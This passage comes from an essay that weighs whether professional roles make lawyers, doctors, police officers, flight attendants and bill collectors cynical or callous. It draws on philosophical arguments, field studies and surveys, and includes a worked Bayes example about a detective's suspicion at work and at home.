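Dare answers these critics mainly by explaining what the role is for. People in a free society disagree about what is good, so they settle on laws and procedures that nobody likes entirely but most can accept. In one small New England town, an out-of-town developer bought the building that housed an artists' cooperative, a source of local pride. His lawyer, a newcomer, did the legal work for raising the rent, and the cooperative had to leave and disbanded. The older lawyers were appalled and thought a real professional would have restrained the client. Dare thinks the newcomer did nothing wrong. The community had decided through its property law what owners and tenants may do, and Dare calls it "spectacular moral arrogance" for a lawyer to reopen that decision on his own authority by withholding help from people whose rights he dislikes.

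His other argument concerns the client. People take important matters to lawyers they barely know and whose work they can't judge. They can't know the lawyer's character, but they can find out the profession's published rules. A client therefore needs to know that the lawyer will follow those rules and will not sacrifice the client to some higher purpose in a sudden "fit of courage".

Dare replies to Postema that the role need not make lawyers less morally sensitive. Lawyers who understand the moral reasons for their role can go on noticing how it harms other people. If they judge a case differently from an outsider, they may have weighed the importance of the role more accurately. This is a good answer to the claim that advocacy must erode moral sensitivity, but Postema wrote that sensitivity *tends* to fade. A lawyer can learn an excellent justification for the role and still recite it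 decades later without thinking about the witness at all. Dare offers no more evidence about lawyers' minds than Postema does.

Other defenders appeal to the client's autonomy. They argue that the law is too complicated for most people to use without help, so a lawyer who refuses to mention a lawful tax loophole overrules both the client and the legislature. Freedman made this argument forcefully, but he conceded that separating professional from personal morality had brought some amorality, and even immorality, into many lawyers' practice. He blamed lawyers for assuming the worst about what their clients want.

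Two lawyers once asked Freedman whether they should point out the other side's oversight in a contract. They had agreed to delete a guarantee that favoured their client, but the other side had missed a broader version of it elsewhere in the documents. Each lawyer was sure he would point it out if the deal were his own. Neither had thought of asking the client, who might have wanted to be just as decent. The story suggests that a lawyer can behave worse for a client than he would for himself without lowering his private standards. But Freedman described these two as more conscientious than most, and they were only predicting how they would act in their own deals.

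Another defence is that advocates do not lie. James Boswell, himself a lawyer, asked Samuel Johnson whether pretending to believe in a client's case might damage a lawyer's honesty, and whether the lawyer might start pretending with his friends too. Johnson said no. He argued that everybody knows clients pay advocates to show warmth, so nobody is deceived, and that a lawyer will no more keep up the act outside court than a paid tumbler will walk about on his hands when he is not performing.

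The convention covers a good deal. When a lawyer tells the jury that the prosecution has proved nothing, no sensible juror takes this as a statement of what he believes. Cross-examination is harder to defend this way. Jurors know that the lawyer is partisan, but they don't know that he has privately learned the neighbour is right, and his questions help his client only if some jurors take them seriously enough to doubt her.

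A convention also does not change what else is true of an act. Luban and Wendel report an argument by Arthur Applbaum, a philosopher of professional ethics, that "taking a deposition" can also be humiliating someone. They compare this to a ballplayer's home run that also breaks a window. Their own example is the litigation over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused infections and left thousands of women sterile. The company's lawyers asked plaintiffs about anal sex, how they wiped themselves, and the names of their sexual partners. The judge allowed the questions as relevant to the cause of the infections. Everyone involved knew the conventions of litigation, but that did not spare the women, many of whom dropped their cases.

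Johnson's comparison of lawyers to tumblers makes an empirical claim, that lawyers leave their professional habits at work, and it may be right. But lawyers have more reason than tumblers to use their skills at home, because being able to make an honest person sound unreliable is quite useful in an argument with a spouse.

### What sort of person each theory needs

In "Legal Ethics and Moral Character" (2010), Alice Woolley and Bradley Wendel used the argument against the critics. They argued that any theory of what lawyers must do implies a picture of what a lawyer must be like to do it. For each picture, they asked whether such a person could function where lawyers work, whether it is realistic to expect many such people, and whether we should want them.

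William Simon holds that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the case at hand. Woolley and Wendel thought this would take brilliant mavericks who get on badly in institutions. They found Luban's ideal lawyer, who may not use the role as an excuse, too moralistic. Their general objection to these reformers was that someone able to resist an institution's pressure will not comply with it easily on ordinary days, when we want compliance. They also criticised Charles Fried, who defends traditional loyalty and compares the lawyer to a friend, because his lawyer might be too complacent about institutions and too uncritical of clients.

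Luban (2010), in *How Must a Lawyer Be?*, replies that "unrealistic" can mean impossible or merely hard. No theory may demand the impossible, but every decent morality demands hard things. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, almost two-thirds of the subjects obeyed an order to give what looked like lethal electric shocks. Refusing was evidently very difficult, but they should still have refused. As for functioning at work, if an honest lawyer doesn't fit into a dishonest firm, that is a reason to criticise the firm. Luban adds that his lawyer looks like a misfit partly because Woolley and Wendel imagine her alone among colleagues who don't share her standards.

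His best reply, about the words "dispositional capacity", is that a *capacity* to resist authority when it is wrong differs from a *disposition* to resist it generally, which would make someone a nuisance. Aristotle places courage between cowardice and recklessness, and a good lawyer can similarly obey and disobey on the right occasions.

Luban makes this distinction to protect his own ideal, but it protects the traditional advocate equally well. The burglar's lawyer needs the capacity to confuse an honest witness, but that doesn't show that he will acquire a disposition to confuse honest people. The habit theories in the previous section are attempts to show that he will.

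Woolley and Wendel's test also applies to their own ideal. According to Luban, they want a lawyer who obeys professional duties as a matter of political principle and can suppress the urge to pass moral judgment. Such a lawyer would be easy to work with and to regulate, but she would also be good at suppressing moral judgment, which Wasserstrom and Postema feared lawyers would learn to do too well.

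### From the job description to the lawyer

These arguments identify dispositions that advocacy rewards. A lawyer who feels little for hostile witnesses will find the work easier than one who lies awake over them, and will probably win more often. But the profession can attract and keep people who already have these dispositions without changing anyone. Lawyers can also learn to perform well while remaining privately uncomfortable for their whole careers. Markovits describes what practising law is like ethically, not psychologically, and says he cannot judge how many lawyers are unhappy or whether the predicament he describes is the reason.

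Most of the argument also concerns litigation, which is only part of what lawyers do. Markovits notes that negotiators and advisers are generally less one-sided, and a lawyer who spends thirty years drafting leases may never have to treat a witness harshly.

Researchers can use the method to decide what to test. If the duty to unsettle truthful witnesses wears down concern for them, defence lawyers should lose more of that concern over the years than prosecutors, who have no such duty. To rule out the possibility that the two groups differed from the outset, a test would have to measure both at the start of their careers, as researchers have done with law students.

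## When suspicion and detachment are skills and when they are faults

Detectives and surgeons can fairly object that much of what outsiders call deformation is competence. A detective who believed everyone would solve few burglaries, and a surgeon who winced at every incision would endanger patients. The objection is stronger for them than for lawyers, because hardly anyone doubts that catching burglars and removing tumours is good. But the objection shows only that the work needs some suspicion or detachment some of the time. Doctors have argued for more than a century about how much detachment they need even at work.

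### Osler's calm

William Osler, who became the most celebrated physician in the English-speaking world, gave his farewell address "Aequanimitas" to medical graduates at the University of Pennsylvania in 1889. Lamb (2018), in *Foreword to Sir William Osler*, calls its central recommendation perhaps his most famous advice to physicians. Eschenroeder, in *Aequanimitas and apathy*, reports that new residents at Johns Hopkins, where Osler went next, still receive a copy of the address.

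Osler ranked "imperturbability" above every other quality in a doctor. He meant coolness and presence of mind in all circumstances, and he wanted students to train their nerves until not even the blood vessels in their faces gave them away. Patients soon lose confidence in a doctor who looks flustered.

Osler wanted doctors to feel less, as well as to show less of what they felt. He thought keen sensibility was a virtue if it didn't make a doctor's hand unsteady, but for everyday practice he preferred "a callousness which thinks only of the good to be effected". "Callousness" is a misleading word for this, since a truly callous doctor wouldn't be thinking of the patient's good. Osler told the graduates to cultivate a "judicious measure of obtuseness" without hardening "the human heart by which we live", but he didn't explain how.

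He also warned that doctors who built up large practices might find too late that their "habit-stricken souls" had no room for gentler influences. He blamed this on being engrossed in work and money, not on the calm he had just recommended. But these doctors also have to stay calm most often, so the two possible causes are hard to separate.

### Detached concern

By the middle of the twentieth century, American medicine called the balance Osler wanted "detached concern". The sociologist Renée Fox developed the idea on the wards of a Boston hospital, where doctors were both caring for desperately ill patients and trying uncertain treatments on them. In 1963 she and the psychiatrist Harold Lief described how medical students learn it. *Healthcare Practitioners' Emotions and the Politics of Well-Being in Twentieth Century Anglo-America* (Moses, Arnold-Forster and Schotland, 2023) summarises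 their account. Students pass through stages, from the anatomy laboratory to the wards, and learn to combine the "counterattitudes" of objectivity and empathy, attaching themselves to the patient while detaching themselves from the sick body. Lief and Fox thought students could become too detached and end up cynical or dejected.

The stages begin with dissecting a corpse. Lief and Fox suggested that the detachment that lets students do this also seems to let them listen to patients without becoming too involved. If so, students become detached from the living as well as the dead before they leave medical school. An abstract in InterNICHE's *Studies Database*, a collection on teaching methods, describes a study that asked students about imagined deaths when they began dissection and again three months later. Their reactions to the deaths of strangers had weakened, but their reactions to the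 deaths of people they knew had grown stronger. The weaker reactions are still a concern, because most of the students' future patients will be strangers.

Detachment doesn't always help with the task, either. Tseng and Lin (2015) interviewed 12 Taiwanese students in focus groups for *"Detached concern" of medical students in a cadaver dissection course*. They found that some had coped with their first shock by detaching themselves, which disrupted their learning. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

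### Halpern's case for feeling something

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, rejected detached concern in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001), partly because she thinks a detached doctor misses things needed for a good diagnosis. A doctor can usually see that a patient is frightened but needs to find out what the patient is frightened of, and Halpern thinks that picking up some of the patient's mood helps the doctor imagine it. Patients also tend to hint at a painful subject before they raise it, often with a gesture. In observational studies that Halpern has cited since, patients said no more when doctors met these hints with questions but little warmth, and gave fuller histories when doctors also responded warmly. These studies can't rule out that patients who were ready to talk made their doctors warmer.

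Detachment could then be a fault even if it is confined to the hospital and never affects the doctor's family. Halpern told I.M. Matters, in *New research links empathy to outcomes* (2013), that a doctor who is curious and concerned about people elsewhere may arrive at work thinking, "I'm supposed to be a scientist and detached."

The usual argument for detachment is that feelings distort judgment. *Emotion Transfer, Emotion Regulation, and Empathy-Related Processes in Physician-Patient Interactions* (2018) mentions a tendency to over-treat patients as one result. Halpern's most disturbing case seems at first to support this. Halpern was on the team treating Ms. G, a pseudonym for a woman in her fifties who had just lost her second leg to diabetes when her husband told her he was leaving her for someone else. She refused the dialysis that was keeping her alive. Within a day her doctors had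 agreed that her future was hopeless and increased her morphine, and she died. But Ms. G had felt just as hopeless after the first amputation and had recovered. She was an artist at the height of her career, and her friends were keeping a daily vigil outside her door.

Halpern thinks the doctors had caught Ms. G's despair without noticing, and so mistook it for a medical judgment. Thinking of themselves as professionals did not stop them from feeling things. Osler might have said that the team needed more coolness. Halpern instead recommends "engaged curiosity", in which doctors ask what they are feeling and what they might be missing about the patient. The case supports her on this, but it also shows that sharing a patient's feelings can be lethal if nobody examines them.

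Stefanello (2021), in *Your pain is not mine*, doubts that doctors should share patients' feelings at all. People most easily share the feelings of those who resemble them, so a doctor who relies on this may serve some patients better than others, and doing it all day is exhausting. Imagining the patient's point of view isn't a safe substitute. Stefanello cites nine experiments in which telling people to take a partner's perspective made them no better at predicting the partner's opinions, and if anything worse. This is a serious problem for doctors who think they can work out what a patient feels, but less of a problem for Halpern's practical advice to ask patients to "tell me what I'm missing".

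Osler and Halpern disagree less than their slogans suggest. A reader replying to *How to be a cool headed clinician*, a modern defence of Osler, wrote that most doctors would want both qualities, and that imperturbability is essential in an emergency or a difficult operation. Halpern accepts that someone with a sore throat may need only the remedy, and that a reserved teenager may find it easier to talk about drugs to a doctor who shows no emotion. The right amount of detachment depends on what the doctor is doing, and a doctor who can't vary it will be bad at part of the job.

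### A pause at work and a pause at dinner

Suspicion also has a right amount, which we can calculate with some invented numbers. Suppose a detective has learned that people often pause before lying. They pause before 70% of lies and 30% of true answers. Half of the answers he hears at work are lies, but only 5% of those he hears at home are. The table shows what happens if he hears a thousand answers in each place.

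| | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 500 | 50 |
| Lies with a pause | 350 | 35 |
| True answers | 500 | 950 |
| True answers with a pause | 150 | 285 |
| Chance that a pause means a lie | 350 out of 500, or 70% | 35 out of 320, or about 11% |

The last row is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The probability of a lie, given a pause, is the share of all pauses that come before lies:

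- at work, (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.70
- at home, (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

The detective reads pauses equally well at work and at home. In both places, a pause multiplies the odds that someone is lying by seven-thirds. But those odds start at one to one at work and only one to nineteen at home. If he assumes the work rate at home, he will think a guest who pauses is 70% likely to be lying, more than six times the true figure of 11%.

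He will also distrust guests who don't pause. If he assumes that guests lie as often as the people he deals with at work, he will put the chance that an unhesitating answer is a lie at 30%, when at home it is about 2%. He would need five independent signs of this strength at home to be as sure of a lie as one pause makes him at work. Such signs are seldom independent. A shy guest, for example, may hesitate, blush and look away, all out of shyness.

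Real signs of lying may be much weaker than this one, which would make the starting rate matter even more. Experiments can test whether trained investigators read those signs better than other people do.

### Three faults that look alike

A dinner guest whose host questions her about her movements can't tell what has gone wrong with the host. There are at least three possible explanations.

He may have a **false belief about people**. He has spent twenty years questioning people the police had some reason to question, and has concluded that people in general lie half the time. He may even overestimate how often suspects lie, because he finds out that a denial was false when the suspect confesses, but may never get confirmation that an honest denial was true.

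Or he may have a **correct belief that he fails to apply**. He would say that his friends hardly ever lie, but when his daughter pauses before telling him where she has been, he reacts as he would in an interview room. William James's veteran likewise dropped his dinner even though he knew he had left the army.

Or he may have **lost his concern for the people he questions**. He correctly believes that a guest who pauses is probably telling the truth, and he knows his question will embarrass her, but he asks it anyway because he doesn't care about her embarrassment. At home, about eight honest people pause for every liar who does. Challenging everyone who pauses makes sense only if exposing one liar does more than eight times as much good as insulting an honest guest does harm. That might be true if he is asking who has been drinking before driving the children home, but not if the question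 is trivial.

Only callousness, the loss of concern, is a vice in itself. The false belief and the misapplied belief are errors, the first from a skewed sample and the second from habit, but either can become a vice if the detective won't correct it. If he learns that his sample was skewed and still believes the worst of people because he enjoys being hard to fool, he has become a cynic. If his daughter has been asking him for years to stop and he hasn't tried, he is to blame for the habit.

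Showing him the table would help to tell the faults apart. If his belief was false, he might change his mind. If he was misapplying a belief, he would agree with every figure and feel embarrassed, but probably do it again. If he had lost his concern, he would also agree with every figure, but would not feel embarrassed.

Researchers have not always kept belief and concern separate. *The Sociology of Medical Education*, Bloom's 1965 review of research on medical students, quotes the psychologist Leonard Eron's definition of cynicism, which begins with "contemptuous disbelief" in people's sincerity. The disbelief might be accurate, but the contempt is an additional attitude. The sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer responded to findings like Eron's by arguing that students were only exchanging naive ideas for realistic ones, as people do elsewhere. Their argument is a good defence of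 the disbelief but not of the contempt. Osler expected his graduates to find quack medicine in their best patients' bedrooms, and he told them to meet such foolishness with patience and "ever-tender charity", because their own weaknesses were much the same.

Doctors can have the same three faults. One who has worked for years in a clinic where many patients exaggerate their pain may think that patients everywhere do. Another doesn't make that mistake, but when her own child breaks an arm, she speaks to him in the detached voice she uses on the ward. A third believes that his patient is in agony but finishes his coffee before he helps.

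### What would count as healthy adaptation

A disposition learned at work is a healthy adaptation if it meets all three of these conditions: the person can switch it off, it stays accurate, and it leaves concern for other people intact.

People are poor judges of whether they can switch a disposition off. In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* (2026), a study of Swedish medical students, a third-year student said that doctors learn to disconnect empathy "more or less temporarily" as a coping strategy. He may be right about himself. But in an essay published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, another medical student describes being deeply affected by holding a cadaver's hand. A few weeks later, a classmate said that the anatomy course could be dehumanising, and the student realised that this once familiar thought had become distant. The student might not have noticed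 the change if the classmate hadn't mentioned it.

Accuracy means that the disposition still follows the facts. A suspicious detective should doubt liars more than honest people, and doubt both less when he moves from suspects to witnesses. A doctor may feel little at the sight of pain, as some brain studies suggest physicians do, but her detachment is inaccurate if she misjudges how much pain the patient is in.

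Concern is the hardest of the three to check, partly because people hide it. Medical students in *Scalpels and Standards* (2025) worried about looking weak in front of their peers if they showed emotion in the anatomy laboratory, so a blank face there is little evidence that a student doesn't care. Looking in the wrong place can also mislead, since someone like MacIntyre's divided executive may show concern only at home. People need to show concern at work too, though it needn't be a feeling. A surgeon operating on a patient under local anaesthetic may feel no emotion as she cuts, but she should stop when the patient says it hurts.

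## Field studies of police, bill collectors and salespeople

Fieldworkers study an occupation by joining it or by spending months beside the people who do it. They can watch a habit form because they hear what an instructor tells a recruit, see what his colleagues laugh at and find out what gets him into trouble. Their studies are the best evidence on how work might change people, but weak evidence on how often it does, since a fieldworker usually knows one police department or sales office. They are also weak evidence on whether the change lasts, since few fieldworkers return ten years later.

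### Danger and authority

Jerome Skolnick, an American sociologist, watched police at work in a California city he called Westville. In *Justice Without Trial* (1966), he argued that the job gives officers a "working personality", a shared way of seeing people and reacting to them. He traced it to the combination of danger, authority and constant pressure to look efficient.

Police officers learn to look for signs of violence because their work is dangerous. They come to recognise what Skolnick called the "symbolic assailant", a person whose gestures, language or clothes they associate with an attack. A man may have his hand in his pocket because it is cold, but an officer who waits to find out takes a risk. Skolnick thought that watching for such signs made officers more suspicious in general.

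Authority isolates police officers from law-abiding citizens, who resent being fined and given orders. Friendships with civilians are also awkward, because a friend who drives home after three drinks forces an officer to choose between the friendship and the law. So officers socialize with one another. This isolation may spread suspicion beyond work as much as habit does, because an officer with few civilian friends has little chance to correct the view of people he gets from suspects.

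If Skolnick is right, officers who face less danger should be less suspicious. In an American city of 7,000 people with almost no violent crime, a researcher found that the police didn't fit Skolnick's description. But small towns may also attract officers who want a quiet life.

Which members of the public officers meet also affects how they see the public. On foot patrol, officers get to know shopkeepers and residents as well as offenders, and researchers have found that they come to see a neighbourhood as a mixture of people with different interests. Recruits, by contrast, may be wary of the public before anyone has threatened them, because weapons and defensive tactics take up the largest part of American academy training and older officers tell them war stories.

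### How recruits learn to lie low

For *Police Socialization* (1972), Van Maanen followed recruits into a large American police department that he called Union City. He joined an academy class as a full member, then spent about three months in the back of patrol cars, watching recruits work with the experienced officers training them. He also gave questionnaires to 136 recruits in four classes, five times at monthly intervals.

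The academy lasted twelve weeks and relied on punishment. A recruit who arrived a minute late or relaxed in his seat might have to work an extra day or write a long essay on the importance of a neat appearance. Only his classmates helped him, and they expected him never to inform on them. He learned that attention from the department usually meant punishment. Six weeks on the street with a training officer confirmed the lesson, which officers summed up as "lie low, hang loose and don't expect too much".

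The recruits had arrived eager, but they soon stopped expecting hard work to earn them anything except personal satisfaction. By the sixth month their attitudes were close to those of officers with two years' service. Their sergeants seemed to approve of the change. Recruits who were more motivated on their first day tended to get better ratings from their sergeants later (a correlation of 0.36), but among recruits in their seventh month, the more motivated ones tended to have worse ratings (−0.41). Each correlation comes from only about thirty people, and the two groups didn't overlap because nobody answered questionnaires for long enough to be in both.

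These findings do not show that police work made the recruits cynical. Van Maanen measured motivation, commitment and satisfaction, but not cynicism, for which Arthur Niederhoffer had devised a scale. The recruits may also have been right about the rewards. Although their commitment to the department fell, it stayed higher than that of bank and hospital employees who had answered the same questions.

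One result does suggest why officers might come to focus on arrests and lose interest in people who merely need help. Recruits came to believe that effort was rewarded only in work likely to lead to an arrest, which took up the least of their time. They expected the least reward for service and paperwork, which took up the most.

Moskos (2015) describes trying to repeat the study in Baltimore in 1999. On his first day at the academy, the acting commissioner cancelled his permission, then let him stay only if he became a real police officer. He joined, and later called the academy "less a learning process than a ritualized hazing to be endured". Recruits were apparently still learning mainly to put up with things, as they had been in Union City thirty years earlier.

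Only two American departments agreed to take Moskos, and he had family or political connections in both cities. Van Maanen negotiated with more than twenty departments for well over a year before one let him in. Most of what sociologists know about police culture therefore comes from departments willing to admit a sociologist, and the departments that weren't willing may be worse.

### Why some officers grew cynical and others did not

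Police officers threaten people for a living. In *Police: Streetcorner Politicians* (1977), the political scientist William Muir described some officers who grew cynical and others who did not. He spent a year studying them in a city he called Laconia. According to a review quoted by the publisher Open Road Media, he watched the officers and talked with them at length about their personal lives and their ideas about society and criminals.

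Muir thought that police officers who have to coerce people could easily conclude that decency is a handicap. They learn that it is hard to threaten people who have nothing to lose or who don't care about what they have, and that threats fail against someone too drunk or furious to understand them. They also learn that an officer with a reputation for brutality may seldom need to be brutal.

How an officer used his power depended partly on his view of human nature and partly on whether he could use force without feeling that it made him a bad person. Cynical officers divided people into the decent and the worthless. Others had what Muir called a tragic outlook, in which everyone suffers and anyone might go wrong, including the officer. The best officers combined a tragic outlook with a clear conscience about necessary force, so they could arrest a violent husband and still see that he was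 desperate. Officers who were comfortable with force but cynical about people tended to be harsh. Those who had a tragic outlook but felt guilty about force tended to hold back when somebody needed protection.

Bernard Williams wanted politicians to stay reluctant to do disagreeable things. Muir's guilty officers show what can go wrong with reluctance, since an officer's scruples don't make a battered wife any safer. But an officer with the tragic outlook keeps much of what Williams wanted, because he still notices what his use of force does to the other person.

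Muir thought talk made much of the difference. Training classes and squads give officers time together to argue about whether it was right to frighten a particular boy or lie to his mother. A good sergeant starts these conversations, and a chief can help by providing proper training and putting such sergeants in charge of patrol squads. An officer who has no chance or no wish to talk is likely to become isolated from his colleagues as well as from the public. He then finds it harder to stay both sympathetic to people and at peace with coercing them.

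Skolnick sees the company of other officers as part of the problem, while Muir sees it as part of the remedy. Both could be right, because the effect depends on what officers say to each other. Union City's recruits talked to colleagues constantly and learned to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Muir may also have cause and effect partly reversed, since an officer who already thinks people are worthless will see little point in discussing how to treat them.

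A review in The New York Review of Books compared Muir's book with Nicholas Alex's interviews with New York officers, who were counting the days to their pensions. Half of them commuted from the suburbs, and they distrusted middle-class New Yorkers as well as the poor. The reviewer cautioned that these were the officers' views as Alex had recorded them. But there was also some evidence from conduct, since as many as 10,000 off-duty New York officers ignored an order to report to their precincts when looting broke out during a blackout. The two books differ in author as well as city, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the police themselves.

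### Surface acting and deep acting

Salespeople and cabin crew have to display feelings as part of the job. In *The Managed Heart*, Hochschild (1983) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In *surface acting*, a person changes only what other people see, for example by putting on a smile. In *deep acting*, the person works on the feeling itself, and the smile follows. She took the idea of deep acting from the Russian theatre director Constantin Stanislavski, who once let friends at a party blindfold him and pretend to operate on him. They behaved so solemnly that he started to tremble and wonder whether they might really cut him open.

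Hochschild sat in on classes at the Delta Airlines training centre in Atlanta and interviewed twenty Delta officials. She also interviewed thirty flight attendants from several airlines for three to five hours each. She chose Delta because it demanded more warmth than its competitors did, so it shows how far an employer can go rather than what is typical.

In one class, an instructor explained how to stay calm with an "irate", the crew's word for an angry passenger. A man had once cursed her and threatened to report her, and she later learned that his son had just died. Since then, she had imagined that something terrible had happened to every irate she met. She used a similar method when a flight attendant with full lips sat snickering at the back of a class, telling herself that people with full lips are compassionate.

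The instructor's theory about lips is nonsense, but it worked, which shows how deep acting can affect beliefs. A worker who wants to change what she feels looks for a thought that would justify the new feeling, and she has little reason to check whether it is true. Here the thought was generous. A flight attendant who does this for years gets a lot of practice giving people the benefit of the doubt, and might become kinder.

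The feeling can also outlast the flight. A first-year attendant told Hochschild that after a long trip she giggled, chattered and phoned her friends, as if she couldn't release herself "from an artificially created elation". This spillover lasted only an evening, and she hoped to get better at coming down.

Many of the more experienced workers had learned to tell when they were acting for the company, and Hochschild thought this separation protected them. Those who put their whole selves into the job were more likely to burn out, and some reported periods of feeling nothing. One heard only "dead words" when a passenger talked. Among those who kept the job at a distance, some blamed themselves for being phony. Others accepted that the job called for acting but grew somewhat cynical about it, saying that they were just illusion makers.

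MacIntyre regarded the separation of self from role as damage in itself, but Hochschild describes a version of it as healthy. Unlike his executives, her flight attendants knew they were separating the two. She thought more control over their working conditions would help all the attendants. When airlines cut the time crews had for each passenger, many attendants could no longer manage deep acting and gave it up, and some "went into robot", pretending to be friendly without trying to hide the pretence.

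### Learning to distrust debtors

Bill collectors have to hold back sympathy for debtors and work up suspicion of them. Hochschild interviewed only five collectors, so her account of their work is a sketch. At the agency she visited, a new man listened to four albums of model calls, learned how to record information and was at a telephone within the hour. A sign in the window told collectors to catch the customer off guard. The boss wanted them to "create alarm", and asked one whether he couldn't get madder than that.

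Collectors curbed their sympathy by thinking of debtors as loafers and cheats, much as flight attendants managed their feelings by thinking of passengers as guests or children. One collector called a woman who owed $370 on a rented piano. She said she was a school principal and the company had never delivered the stool. He told her the conversation was ridiculous and slammed down the phone. She complained to the piano company, and the next day his boss laughed and congratulated him. The collector told Hochschild that this was what was nice about the business.

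The job strongly rewarded callousness, but several collectors didn't believe what it asked them to believe. One thought most debtors were honest and would try to pay, but said his boss would fire him for saying so. Another collected for a diaper service that charged customers for diapers they had supposedly kept, and so many customers denied it that he privately took their side. These collectors were surface acting, and it doesn't seem to have lowered their opinion of people, though they still frightened debtors who owed very little.

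An experienced collector said he got tough with debtors sooner than a beginner would because he recognized the signs sooner. He tended to believe people who had written to the company about a problem, and to doubt those who complained about the goods only after he had tracked them down. When people admitted the debt and said they had no work, he let them pay in small instalments. He was at least more suspicious of some debtors than others, though nobody checked how often he was right.

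High turnover also affected who worked at the agency. Hochschild thought that people who disliked the work soon quit, while those who stayed had probably learned to escalate a quarrel much earlier in life. One said he would rather do eight hours of collecting than four hours of telephone sales, because in sales you had to be nice. Someone who met only the veterans might think the job had made them hard, when they may have been hard before they started.

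### Scripts for selling insurance

An employer can also script what its workers say. In *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), the sociologist Robin Leidner compared McDonald's with Combined Insurance, whose agents sold policies door to door. She took the agents' training course and went out with a sales team. The agents memorised a script and ways of dealing with customers who tried to say no. They also learned the founder's "Positive Mental Attitude", a philosophy the company recommended for life as well as for selling.

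According to the synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, some McDonald's workers resented their scripts, but others found that the scripts made the job simpler and gave them some protection from unpleasant customers. A worker needn't take it personally if a customer sneers at a greeting that head office wrote. She may also not think of the greeting as her own, in which case reciting it is less likely to change her.

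Combined Insurance wanted its agents to believe in their pitch as well as recite it. An agent who thinks of his pitch as a trick may come to despise either the pitch or the customers who fall for it. One who sincerely believes that every customer needs the policy avoids that cynicism, but his optimism can still make him manipulative, because he has lost a reason to stop when a customer says she can't afford it.

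Training of this kind doesn't always work. *I Am Quite a Genuine Person*, a study of sales advisers, examines the limits of attempts to get them to treat customers as a means to a sale. It attributes the advisers' behaviour to the dispositions and experience they brought to the job, and to local conditions where they sold. An adviser who has always thought of himself as honest may leave out the parts of the training he dislikes.

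### Idealism in medical school

Cynicism can also go away. Howard Becker began fieldwork at the University of Kansas Medical School in the autumn of 1955. Becker (1993) admits in *How I Learned What a Crock Was* that he had little idea what he would do there beyond "hanging around with the students". Blanche Geer later joined the team, and she and Becker published "The Fate of Idealism in Medical School" in 1958.

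The students arrived wanting to help people. In their first year they found far more to learn than anyone could, and hardly any patients to help, so they studied what they thought their teachers would ask in examinations. They began to sound cynical about their courses. On the wards they still had to satisfy their teachers, and they tended to see a patient as a chance to learn.

The medical students used the word "crock" for a patient who had many complaints but no detectable physical disease. Becker kept asking what they meant by it, and found that they resented these patients largely because the patients taught them nothing they could use later. It was still an ugly word for a person who felt ill, but the resentment came from the students' need to gain experience quickly, which a doctor with an established practice no longer has.

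As graduation approached, the students talked more about how they would treat their own patients, and their idealism returned, now better informed. Becker and Geer concluded that the cynicism had been a response to the school and faded as the students began to look beyond medical school. A police recruit has no similar departure to look forward to, because he stays in the department that taught him to lie low.

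Accounts of American medical schools from the 1980s are less hopeful. They describe students who come to identify with doctors instead of patients towards the end of their training. The doctors who remained humane seem to have been humane when they entered medical school, which would make admissions more important than anything the school did later. Becker and Geer's article covers its students only up to graduation, when they had plans for their future patients but had not yet had to see forty a day.

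## Surveys and long-term studies of professionals

A researcher with a questionnaire can reach hundreds of people and question them again years later, unlike a fieldworker in a single department. Many researchers have instead questioned newcomers and veterans at the same time, which is cheaper. The best-known claim from these surveys is that police officers grow more cynical during their first several years of service.

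### Police cynicism by years of service

Arthur Niederhoffer, a New York police officer who became a sociologist, studied police cynicism in *Behind the Shield* (1967). He gave 220 of the city's officers a 20-item questionnaire and added up each person's answers to get a cynicism score. Recruits scored lowest. Scores were higher among officers with more service, up to about seven to ten years, and lower among those who had served longer. Niederhoffer thought this cynicism was an unintended consequence of efforts to make the police more professional.

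Niederhoffer compared different officers at different stages of their careers, so these figures don't show that individual officers become more cynical in their first decade and less cynical in their second. The men with ten years' service had joined the force about a decade before the recruits, and may have differed from them from the start. The veterans were also the ones who had stayed, and more cynical colleagues may have left as soon as they qualified for a pension.

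When researchers gave the scale to recruits in their first week and to officers with about 20 years' service, the experienced officers were again more cynical. The late-career decline in cynicism is less certain. *Career stage and cynicism among police chiefs*, which used a national survey of 1,120 chiefs, found that their cynicism did not decrease with experience, although an earlier study had found that it did.

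The survey of chiefs also separated cynicism towards insiders, cynicism towards outsiders and cynicism about dedication. An officer who thinks headquarters promotes the wrong people is cynical about his employer, and may be right, but he needn't think any worse of the people he meets on patrol. A single total score can't distinguish between these kinds of cynicism.

Regoli, Crank and Rivera (1990), in *Construction and Implementation of an Alternative Measure of Police Cynicism*, noted that researchers had often tried to work out which separate attitudes Niederhoffer's 20 items measure by grouping items that people tend to answer alike. They kept finding new groups, which seemed to be unique to the place they were studying. If the items group differently in each department, an officer in New York and an officer in Denver could have the same score without sharing an attitude.

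### Depersonalisation and burnout

Researchers who study nurses, doctors and social workers often measure burnout. Their usual questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. It covers emotional exhaustion, a reduced sense of accomplishment, and *depersonalisation*, which means treating the people you serve as if they were objects. Depersonalisation is the part closest to callousness. Respondents report how often they have feelings such as not really caring what happens to some of the people in their care.

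For one of the depersonalisation items, respondents report whether they have become more callous since they took the job. A researcher would need years of data to establish this, but respondents have to judge it from memory. Their answers also depend on their standards. A conscientious nurse who snapped at a patient yesterday may report that she has become more callous, while a colleague who snaps at patients every day may not.

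Burnout can also pass. A doctor who stops seeing patients as people during a bad winter and recovers over the summer was exhausted, and her character may not have changed. Researchers who survey her only once, in February, can't distinguish her from a colleague who will be just as cold in August.

The version for students measures "cynicism" instead of depersonalisation. Here, cynicism means doubting that their studies are interesting or useful, which has little to do with a low view of people. *Trajectories of medical students' empathy nowadays*, a study of 1,667 students at the University of Lausanne, included this measure among many possible influences on empathy. The connection between cynicism and empathy was weaker than what is conventionally considered small.

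### Marketers and lawyers

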